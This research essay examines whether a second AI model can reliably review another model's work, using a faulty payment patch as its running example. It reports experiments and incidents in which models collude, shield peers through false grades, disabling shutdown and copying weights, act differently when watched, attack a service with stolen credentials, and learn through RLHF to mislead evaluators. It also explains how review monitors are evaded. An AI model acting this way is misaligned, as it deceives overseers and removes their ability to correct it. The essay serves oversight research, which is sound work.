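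The overseer therefore needs some evidence of quality from outside the panel. For the payment patch, this could be a test in which a simulated card processor charges the card and then drops the reply. The test would reveal the double charge even if every judge had approved the code, but someone has to think of running it, and a panel that missed the possibility of a lost reply is unlikely to suggest it.

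## Could the producer sway or collude with the second model?

A second model can understand the double charge and still approve the payment patch. The producer's explanation may have convinced it that the risk was already dealt with (*persuasion*), or the model may have kept quiet about the fault to help the producer (*collusion*). A model that shared the producer's blind spot would also approve the patch, so the overseer would see the same verdict in all three cases.

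METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case that is hard to classify. While studying the July attack on Hugging Face, METR's investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another Sol agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first write-up may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

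METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which suggests that the agents persuaded it. But Sol also made mistakes such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart, so poor judgement could explain some of this. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any.

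### Telling the three apart

An overseer can learn more by changing one thing at a time and asking again. If the second model has approved the payment patch, these are the results to expect:

| What the overseer does | Shared blind spot | Persuasion | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the producer's explanation | Model still misses the fault | Model reports the fault | Model still keeps quiet |
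| Asks, without showing the patch, what can go wrong if a reply is lost | Model doesn't mention double charges | Model mentions double charges | Model probably mentions double charges |
| Puts the same fault in a stranger's patch, with no explanation | Model still misses the fault | Model reports the fault | Model reports the fault |

None of these results is conclusive. A model may be able to describe lost replies yet overlook the possibility while reading 600 lines of code, which would look like collusion in the first two tests. If it reports the fault only in a stranger's patch, the cause could be self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues think has similar consequences to collusion but probably different causes. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so the overseer needs to repeat each test.

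The second model's written reasoning, when the overseer can access it, is better evidence of collusion than its approvals alone. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model Organisms of Collusion*, had models review advice that steered a research team towards a less safe option. They counted an approval as collusion only if the reviewer's reasoning had identified the sabotage. Ordinary models approved 71% to 79% of the bad advice, but the researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the cases, so counting approvals alone would have wrongly suggested widespread collusion.

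### What collusion would require

Suppose the second model has found the double charge. To conclude that it will keep quiet for the producer's sake, we need four premises:

1. It has an aim that its silence would serve.
2. It recognises whose work it is reading.
3. It expects the other model to act likewise, so that its silence won't be wasted.
4. It judges the risk of exposure acceptable.

A fresh copy of the producer has the same aims as the producer, so it aims to get faulty code accepted only if the producer does. A related but differently trained model from the same developer may have learned a similar aim from similar rewards, although its further training could have weakened or replaced that aim. A model from another developer would need its own reason to help a competitor's product, which might be a general tendency to protect other models. A weak model may not pursue any aim consistently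 enough to collude, but it could still judge the work too leniently out of a habit of being kind.

A copy of the producer can also recognize the producer's work most easily, since models can to some extent identify their own text. A patch written in a project's house style gives fewer clues than an essay. An outside model may be unable to identify which model wrote the patch but may still infer that some model did, which would be enough for collusion if it tends to protect models generally. The overseer can also reveal which model wrote the patch by leaving that model's name in the log.

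A copy differs most from the other models on the third premise. It can predict what the producer would do by considering what it would do itself, without exchanging any messages. A relative can do this less reliably, and a model from another developer has much less information to base a prediction on. A weak model may be unable to predict a much stronger one at all. The argument could hold without this premise, though, because a model that simply aims to protect the producer doesn't need to expect anything in return.

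The overseer has the most influence over the fourth. A model has less reason to hide a fault if a test, another reviewer or an angry customer is likely to reveal it. A copy of the producer presumably weighs that risk the same way the producer does. A model from another developer may be more or less cautious, and a weak model may misjudge the risk and hide the fault clumsily.

The argument needs all four premises, so how fragile it is depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being true. All four would hold less than 1% of the time if they were independent (0.3⁴ = 0.008), but 30% of the time if they always held or failed together. For a copy, they probably come close to holding or failing together, because the same weights determine its aims, expectations and attitude to risk. A model from another developer gives the overseer more chances for one of the premises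 to fail.

Researchers who use a copy of an untrusted model to monitor it assume that the copy might cover for the original. Rivera and colleagues found that ordinary models colluded only after being trained to, and that correcting one known kind of collusion greatly reduced the other kinds but didn't eliminate them.

### Models that protect other models

Several recent experiments have tested whether models will protect another model when asked to assess it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary office tasks in which doing the job properly would get another model shut down. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, describes the tasks. In one, the model had to score 20 of another model's answers against a benchmark, knowing that a low total would get the other model shut down. The researchers had chosen answers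 that deserved to fail. In another, the model had to grade a year of financial results from A to C. The results showed steady losses and deserved a C, which would trigger the shutdown.

Potter and colleagues tested eight models without instructing them to protect anyone. A file or a memory summary described each model's past work with another model and how well it had gone. All eight showed some protective misconduct, including deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown and copying the other model's weights to another server. The highest rate was 99%, though that maximum covers every kind of misconduct, not just false grades. Models protected cooperative partners more, but they also protected uncooperative ones. This is some evidence that a model can protect a producer even without the prospect of a favour in return.

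The replication covered five of the models and found the same tendency, but not always at the same strength. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Its other findings are more useful for choosing a reviewer:

- Four models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as a model that might be shut down. They may simply dislike giving a verdict that harms someone, in which case a reviewer from another developer could be just as lenient.
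- Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more of the behaviour than larger ones. So a weak reviewer isn't necessarily a neutral one.
- In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. A shared blind spot can't explain those cases.

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang ran a separate experiment with four models, most of them older. Some overrode the shutdown decision, some refused to take part on principle, and some complied fully, so the behaviour isn't universal. A refusal does much less harm than a false grade, because the overseer can see that the review didn't happen and ask another model.

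These results don't show that a reviewer will hide a bug in a payment patch. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Potter and colleagues defined the behaviour by its outcomes and made no claim about social motives. The tasks also included information about the reviewer's history with the author and the consequences of a bad grade, and a code reviewer rarely has either. An overseer can keep it that way by leaving the consequences for the author out of the reviewer's instructions.

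### Does using many different models prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion among AI systems is avoidable even if they are far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* summarises his argument as saying that collusion gets harder to establish as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and more adversarial. Adding more systems can also make it harder. Developers can easily create these conditions, and they have practical reasons to want specialists, auditors and competitors anyway.

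The argument works because collusion succeeds only if every reviewer keeps quiet. If each of five reviewers has an 80% chance of hiding the double charge, and they decide independently, all five will hide it about 33% of the time. With ten reviewers, that falls to about 11%. Each reviewer also risks being exposed if it stays silent and another reports the fault.

Critics of this view doubt that the models would be independent. Very capable systems might each work out that they would all do better by cooperating, in which case an added reviewer would cooperate too. Leading models also make many of the same mistakes, so models from different developers may be less varied in other respects than they seem. Some people who accept Drexler's argument about large, carefully designed groups still expect one author and one critic to collude once both are capable enough.

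Drexler's side can answer that they claim only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't wouldn't refute them. That is fair, but overseers still have to find out whether their own arrangement does. Most overseers who ask a second model to check a patch are using the kind of pair that worries the critics.

The Hugging Face attack shows that having many agents gives little protection against collusion when they lack variety and adversarial roles. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they believed it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information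 for the others.

These agents were coordinating on hacking exercises that OpenAI had given them. None had been asked to assess another's work, so this was not a case of a reviewer covering for an author. The agents could also talk to one another and had the same goal, which was to find a way to fool the program that scored them. About 95% ran on a single research model and the rest on Sol, so the cooperation did cross from one model to another, but both models came from OpenAI.

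At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's report. But Drexler's argument also requires such an agent to report the others, because refusing to join a scheme doesn't by itself protect the overseer.

### Should the critic read the producer's explanation?

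The producer may mention in its explanation that it tried and failed to reuse the reference number, which would prompt a good critic to check whether customers could pay twice. But it might write "Retries are safe because the processor ignores duplicates". This is false for a patch that changes the number with each retry, and a critic that accepts it will stop looking for double payments.

A producer's account of how serious a problem is deserves particular suspicion. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models' reports of their own misbehaviour with a judge's assessment. The models identified the type of misbehaviour reasonably well, but they understated its severity so consistently that their ratings were almost useless. A critic could therefore use such a report to decide where to look but ignore its severity rating.

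Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can have its actions checked by a second model that doesn't see the agent's own messages. Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. In *auto mode*, a classifier model decides instead whether to allow risky actions. This model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". It also removes the results of commands and web searches, mainly because they might contain hostile instructions from outsiders. Auto mode became the default on several plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

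Anthropic found that when the second model could also read the agent's messages and the results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So the second model needed to know the intent behind an action, and it could get that from the user.

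The comparison doesn't isolate persuasion, because the agent's messages and the results were included together. Anthropic thinks the shorter text may also have been easier to read. Removing the agent's arguments didn't make the second model hard to mislead. The finished system let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

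An overseer shouldn't copy this whole design for reviewing finished work. The second model in auto mode has to decide whether the user authorised an action, but a critic of the payment patch has to decide whether the code works. Command results can be the most valuable part of the log for that critic, since they include the error that made the producer change the reference number. Anthropic accepts a similar drawback even in auto mode. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

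It makes sense to first give the critic the user's request, the patch and the log of actions and results, but not the producer's explanation. Song's results on hiding the request were too uncertain to justify doing so. After writing down its objections, the critic can read the explanation and say which objections it would drop. The overseer keeps the objections from before and after as two lists. If "customers may pay twice" is missing from the second list, the overseer can check whether the explanation answered that objection or only sounded confident. This reduces persuasion but doesn't rule it out, because the log may still contain some of the producer's arguments, for instance in code comments.

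### Giving the critic a reason to speak up

Withholding the explanation doesn't help if the critic would keep quiet about faults anyway. A developer can discourage this during training by rewarding the critic for each fault that a person or a test confirms. The critic then misses a reward if it doesn't report the double charge. The reward should depend only on the critic's findings, because also rewarding it when the producer's patch passes would give it an incentive to hide faults.

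But rewarding the critic for confirmed faults can't penalize it for staying silent about a fault that nobody else knows about. Planting faults in the training examples, as in CriticGPT's training, avoids this problem. The critic may also learn to report faults that are easy to confirm and neglect those that take days to verify.

A critic trained differently from the producer is less likely to share its aims or recognize it. Such a critic may also bring new knowledge, so it is a sensible choice even if collusion turns out to be rare. However, the shielding experiments suggest that different training won't remove a general reluctance to give damaging verdicts. The critic may also still share the producer's aims, because developers train their models in such similar ways.

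An overseer can also test the critic's honesty by planting known faults in the work it reviews. A missed fault proves little by itself, because the critic may have been unable to find it. The overseer should therefore plant faults of similar difficulty in the producer's patches and in patches by unrelated authors. The critic might report 40 of 50 faults in the other authors' patches but only 30 of 50 in the producer's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, so the critic would probably be treating the producer differently, whether through collusion or a milder bias. With 20 faults in each set, the same percentage gap would arise by chance about one time in six.

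Such a test is much better at detecting a general habit of concealing faults than a rare decision to conceal one, even though that one may matter most. If a critic conceals 1 in 100 of the faults it recognises, a test in which it recognises 50 faults will find no concealment about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

The critic may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in Potter and colleagues' experiments, some critics pretended to grade fairly when they thought people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. The overseer therefore has to make planted faults look like the producer's ordinary mistakes and mix them into real work. A critic that then reports nearly all of them has shown that it can find such faults and usually discloses them, but it could still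 withhold a fault it considers more important than the planted ones.

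## Does an explanation help people judge, or only persuade them?

A critic that reports the double charge has helped only if the overseer then rejects the patch or has it fixed. An explanation should also lead to better decisions, so we can measure whether overseers accept sound work and reject faulty work more often with it than without it. This is a better measure than the explanation's clarity or the reader's confidence, which people often use, because a fluent account of a faulty patch can do well on both.

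Suppose an overseer reviews 100 patches, of which 60 are sound and 40 are faulty (all the numbers are invented):

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patches accepted | 45 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Faulty patches accepted | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| All patches accepted | 61 | 82 |
| Right decisions | 69 | 66 |

With the explanation, the overseer approves 21 more patches but makes three fewer correct decisions. The explanation has made the overseer more willing to approve any patch, including faulty ones.

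The result also depends on how many patches are faulty. If 90 of the 100 were sound and the overseer still accepted the same proportion of each kind, right decisions would rise from about 74 to 84, even though seven faulty patches would get through instead of four. An explanation that only makes people more trusting will therefore seem to help whenever the producer is usually right. To detect this, researchers need to report separately how often people accept sound work and how often they accept faulty work.

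### How training for approval makes errors convincing

Many developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the people who judge the answers. They used two tasks:

- *Reading.* A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
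- *Programming.* A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one training signal based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on preferences that users had expressed on a public chatbot site. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, but they had noticed that their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

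| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong work accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. People judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become careless.

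Before training, the reading model often argued badly for wrong answers, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

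The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. The programming evaluators also judged code without an explanation, so only the reading results show that the models' explanations of their answers became more misleading. But the training signal does seem to be responsible, because when the researchers rewarded the models for actually being right, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

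A separate explainer can learn the same habit. Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise another model's patches, using users' ratings of the summaries. Users who can't check the patch will probably prefer "All 14 tests pass" to "I couldn't establish what happens if the reply is lost", so the summariser can learn to favour reassuring statements even if it has no stake in the patch. The developer could instead reward the summariser when readers reach the right verdict, but this requires patches whose faults the developer already knows.

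### One model arguing, or two

An overseer who reads only one model's account usually gets only one side. Researchers study this situation as *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and a less informed judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

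Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared the two using questions about science-fiction stories. The models arguing could read the story, but the judges could not. The judges saw only the arguments and any quotations, which a program marked as verified if they matched the text. The single consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges' accuracy was:

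| Help the judge received | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. When language models were the judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Verdicts became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because a consultant has no opponent to challenge it when it is wrong.

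Questioning the consultant often didn't help. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of it. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that didn't. Judges couldn't tell whether it was hiding contrary evidence or no such evidence existed. An overseer who asks the producer whether the payment patch is safe has the same problem.

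Debate can also fail, and human judges reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates. One model in every debate attacks the correct answer, so a wrong verdict means the judge believed a mistaken critique. The most common cause was poor choice of quotations by the model defending the correct answer, which contributed to 67% of these errors. An overseer who reads a critique of a sound patch may similarly reject the patch if nobody gives a good reply.

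The judges in this experiment needed help partly because they couldn't see the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with only language models as judges. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judges, debate beat both consultancy and answering without help for all but the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the article.

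On mathematics, logic, science and general-knowledge questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but gave little or no gain over answering without help. GPT-3.5 improved somewhat, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate also made no clear difference on questions with images. A patch falls somewhere between these cases, because the overseer can open all 600 lines but may not have time to read them. A debate that points to the right line could still help.

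Consultants that argue for the wrong answer half the time are also an unfair comparison, because most producers try to be right. Kenton and colleagues ran a version in which the consultant argued for the answer it believed. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, who found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the model's wrong choices but accepted slightly fewer of its right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, judges still reached more correct verdicts overall with the unopposed consultant, because it was right 88% of the time. Overall accuracy has the same problem here as in the patch example, and an overseer who worries most about accepting a faulty patch might still prefer the debate.

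Recent work with people gives debate some further support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give.

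The benefit didn't reliably extend to models acting as judges. When the judges' instructions contained no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (narrowly missing statistical significance) and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer who lets a weaker model make the final decision can't assume that a debate will help it.

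In the main experiments by Khan, Kenton, Carro and their colleagues, both debaters were copies of the same model. The improvement over consultancy therefore came from having a second copy argue the other side, and we can't tell from these experiments whether a different model would argue it better.

### What explanations do to people's verdicts

Ordinary explanations, without a debate, have a mixed record with human readers. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested them on code in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition holds and raises an error if it doesn't. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion correctly described what its function did.

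Programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and faulty ones only 49% of the time, but they were about equally confident in both cases. One faulty assertion tested a function that returned the items two lists had in common, without repeats. The assertion compared the result with a list that could contain repeats, so it would sometimes reject a correct result.

Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, also written by a model. The comment could match the assertion exactly, add a condition, leave one out, or do both. Overall, comments didn't make the programmers more accurate. Compared with exact comments, poor ones multiplied the odds of a right verdict by 0.58. Someone who would be right 65% of the time with an exact comment would be right about 52% of the time with a poor one. Poor comments also made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 out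 of 5, compared with 3.99). The functions were short, so these results may not apply to a 600-line patch, where the reader depends more on the explanation.

A study that measures only trust can miss this effect. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants saw AI reviews of real code changes with different amounts of explanation. The explanations changed how much people trusted and agreed with the reviews, and more explanation may have led developers to question the AI's recommendations more often. That would be an improvement or a loss depending on whether the recommendations they questioned were wrong.

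Research on factual claims suggests that people do better with evidence than with an argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences from Gemini's answers. They trained a fact-checking model to help by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. People got this help on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these, while people working without it were right about 71.3%.

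People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing them only the search results and quotations improved their accuracy without causing this overreliance. Using the fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident, and the judgments of people with this evidence elsewhere, gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The advantage faded as people gained experience, until the evidence no longer helped and the kinds of help that steered people towards a verdict did harm.

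Khan and colleagues found something similar with a language model as judge. The model was more accurate when it was given only quotations than when it was also given arguments. For the payment patch, an explainer could show the line that creates a new reference number and the error that led to it, and leave the overseer to decide whether the retry is safe. The overseer would still need to know why the reference number matters. The explainer also chooses what to show, and can mislead people by choosing badly.

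The fact-checker had a separate job from the model that answered the user, so having a separate model explain the work doesn't by itself prevent over-reliance. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already found that people relied too heavily on a model's explanations when they were wrong. People checked claims faster with the explanations than with a search engine and were about as accurate. Explanations that presented both sides reduced the over-reliance, but people still did no better than with search. An explanation that saves time without changing overall accuracy can still be useful, provided that the errors it adds aren't the more serious ones.

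People are probably easiest to mislead when they most need an explanation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people of false claims as easily as true ones when people had little confidence in their own answer. People who were confident of the truth were harder to talk out of it. An overseer who doesn't know what happens to a charge after a lost reply lacks that protection.

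### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Overseers might hope to protect themselves by doing research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 people, who answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

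People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people could have matched either group by accepting every answer without doing any research.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer and wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct. Domain experts later reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model that has made a mistake may be bad at suggesting where to look for it, though another model might have written equally weak questions.

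Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential earlier experiment in which people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it doesn't protect them from the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

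Some assistance did help people judge. People who read the critiques in Saunders and colleagues' study found more flaws, and Kirchner and colleagues' contractors judged solutions more accurately when the model writing them had learned to write for a weak verifier. The second result is the only one here from people judging mathematics, and it concerns school arithmetic.

### The comparison that would settle the matter

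None of these studies kept the work the same and varied only whether the model that produced it or a separate model explained it. Kaufman and colleagues came close. They kept each assertion the same and changed the comment, but they sorted the comments by quality, not by author. Recchia and colleagues kept the answers the same and added guidance from the model that produced the answers, but no group received guidance from another model.

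An experiment could make the comparison directly. Two coding models, A and B, would each write patches for the same set of problems. Researchers would establish which patches were faulty through thorough testing and expert review, and would include faults that the models had made by accident as well as planted ones. Programmers would then accept or reject each patch within a fixed time, under one of four arrangements:

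1. The patch alone, with no explanation.
2. An explanation by the producer, in the conversation where it wrote the patch.
3. An explanation by a fresh copy of the producer, which has the patch and the complete log.
4. An explanation by the other model, which has the same patch and log.

The explainers would follow the same instructions and length limit, and the programmers wouldn't know which model wrote each explanation. No programmer would see the same patch twice. Comparing the second and third arrangements would show the effect of staying in the original conversation, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of changing the model.

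Both models have to write patches, or the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one. Suppose programmers reached the right verdict at these rates (again invented), with each explainer working in a fresh context:

| | A explains | B explains |
|---|---|---|
| Patches by A | 62% | 70% |
| Patches by B | 66% | 68% |

Having a different model explain a patch adds only 3 percentage points, since models average 68% when explaining each other's patches and 65% when explaining their own. The gain appears to be 8 points when only A's patches are counted, but 5 of those points are due to B being the better explainer on average, at 69% compared with 64%.

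The researchers would report verdicts on sound and faulty patches separately, along with confidence and time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the share of faulty patches that people accept, they would need about 360 judgements of faulty patches under each arrangement. If they also collected as many judgements of sound patches, and each judgement took ten minutes, the reviewing would take 480 hours across all the arrangements. They would need more judgements if the same people judged several patches or several people judged the same patch. But Khan and colleagues' human study took over a thousand hours, so the experiment is feasible.

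Ordinary patches would show how the arrangements handle honest errors and habitual overstatement. To study deliberate deception, the researchers would also have to instruct the producer to hide a fault in some patches and write explanations that conceal it. The producer's extra information could then work against the overseer, because it would let the producer leave out exactly that fault.
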